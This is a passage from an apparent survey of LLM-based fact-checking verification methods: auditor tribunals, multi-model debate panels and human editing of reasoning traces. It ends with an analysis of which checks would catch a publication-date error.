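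The Tribunal worked better as a second opinion. Using its verdict, or the judge's when the Tribunal abstained, raised accuracy by 3 to 10 points. The 9B judge's correct verdicts rose from 186 to 195, about the same as with the vote of five and for similar compute. But in each arrangement, the Tribunal also overturned six to eight of the judge's correct verdicts.

The Tribunal's checks can miss irrelevant evidence. In one case, the researchers withheld the real evidence on the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and supplied only passages about other claims. One passage said that a statement came from a prank website called React 365. In the all-9B Tribunal, both proposers quoted this passage as refuting the claim, and the auditor agreed. The quotation passed the program's check because it was genuine, but it had nothing to do with veganism.

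The other claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP. The evidence gave figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%, and three of the single judges correctly refuted the claim. With the 27B model in every role, the proposers and the auditor also agreed that the figures refuted it. But a rule required the claim to state the period of any numerical comparison, and this claim stated none. All six tested versions of the Tribunal abstained.

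### Letting the reviewers debate

Reviewers can also read one another's arguments before they vote. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) assembled a panel of three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, acting as a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert. Each copy judged every claim independently, read the others' arguments, and could then revise its verdict.

On 500 WiCE claims, half of them supported, the panel failed to accept 20.5% of the supported claims, compared with 12.5% for a single GPT-5 mini. The panel was 4.1 points more accurate on unsupported claims but 2 points less accurate overall, and the overall difference could be due to chance. The panel and the single judge used different models, so the panel may have been stricter for reasons other than debate. On VitaminC, another Wikipedia dataset, the panel's acceptance rate for supported claims was 18 points higher than the single judge's.

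Ji also reports that only 29.6% of the changed WiCE verdicts were correct after the change. That figure is based on 2,732 changes, which cannot all come from the main comparison, because it had 3,000 trials and two systems that are each right more than 80% of the time can differ on at most about 36% of them.

The second round of arguments mostly repeated the first, and the reviewer who spoke first tended to pull the panel towards its side. Ji concludes that the panel mainly shifted how readily it accepted claims, because all three reviewers used the same model and saw the same evidence. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that debate improved little on a majority vote of the initial answers and made unanimous wrong answers more common. Agreement after a debate is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between reviewers who worked separately.

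Debate worked better in *VeRA* (2026), where models checked 195 proposed answers to 58 problems. Compared with a single GPT-5.2 judge, debate cut average false acceptances from 24.7 to 3.0 and average false rejections from 27.7 to 21.0. It used up to 25 model calls per answer instead of one, so the extra calls may explain some of the gain. It still rejected more than a third of the correct answers, in some cases because a reviewer raised an incorrect mathematical objection.

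### Letting a person correct the trace

When a person points out a mistake in a model's reasoning in conversation, the faulty step stays in the text the model reads. *Co-FactChecker* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) edits the reasoning trace instead.

1. A reasoning model judges the claim and shows its trace.
2. An expert comments on the trace in ordinary language.
3. A small language model, the editor, turns each comment into an edit. It can delete a step, rewrite it, or add guidance at the end.
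4. The system removes the old verdict, and the reasoning model continues from the edited trace to a new one.

They tested this on 987 claims from four fact-checking websites (ExClaim) and 172 claims from Snopes that are neither wholly true nor wholly false (AmbiguousSnopes). Many of the labels, such as "mostly true" and "mixture", are close in meaning, which helps explain the low scores. The figures are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1.

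| Method | ExClaim | AmbiguousSnopes |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Feedback in conversation | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Feedback as edits to the trace | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Added guidance only, with no steps deleted or rewritten | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The "expert" in these tests was GPT-4o-mini, which was given the correct label and the published fact-check and first had to say whether the model's label was right. The tests therefore measure how well a model uses feedback from someone who already knows the answer, an advantage a real fact-checker would not have. The lead over conversation is also uncertain, because its 95% interval includes zero on both datasets.

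Sahnan and colleagues offer a proof that editing is better than conversation, but it assumes the point in doubt, that a faulty step always does some harm while it remains in the text. Their own results suggest that the harm is small, since scores fell by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the editor could add guidance but had to leave faulty steps in place. If an irrelevant detail gained much weight just by appearing in the trace, deleting it should have made a bigger difference.

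Two professional fact-checkers and three researchers also tried the system, using a pool of 14 claims. They generally preferred editing to conversation, and rated this kind of collaboration 3.3 out of 5 for its potential to speed up their work. In one session the editor misread a comment and made the wrong changes, and the participant struggled to correct the reasoning. Some participants also complained that the model speculated about missing details instead of recognising that its evidence was insufficient.

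### Which checks would catch a publication-date error

None of these studies counted publication-date errors, so we have to infer each check's likely effect from its design. In the Harwick example, the article is dated 15 March and gives the closure date only as "on Tuesday", so the judge would reject the true date of 14 March.

Requiring a citation would not help, because the judge can quote "Published Wednesday 15 March 2023" word for word. It might work better to require a judge that rejects a claim over a date to quote the words that date the event, which here are "on Tuesday".

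The four validation rules would also miss the error. If the judge answers "refuted" and marks the article as refuting the claim, the verdict and the article's label agree. If it answers "not enough information", the rules change nothing. The judge's prompt warns against confusing the time of a statement with the time a source recorded it, but only for claims about what somebody said. The prompt also includes the correct instruction that different dates for the same event can contradict each other, but this would encourage a judge that had already mistaken 15 March for the date of the closure to answer "refuted".

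Several copies of one model may well repeat the mistake, just as the three different models all misread old forecasts about the S&P 500. An auditor that handles dates well could catch it, especially if it isn't told what the quotation is supposed to prove. But a rule as rigid as the one in the Kenya case could then block the correct answer, because the words "14 March" don't appear in the article.

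A person has the best chance of correcting the error, by explaining that Tuesday was the 14th. But someone has to notice the error first, and a reviewer who has noticed it could change the verdict directly. Editing the trace would mainly be useful for recording a correct explanation.

An automatic check could catch this error. Whenever a verdict depends on a date, a second model call would record the event date and the publication date separately, and the words that establish each. A program would then compare the claim with the event date only. If the result contradicted the verdict, the judge would have to look at the claim again, whereas the existing rules would make the system abstain. The check would still fail if the second call recorded 15 March as the date of the closure, so developers would need to test it on articles published a day after the event.
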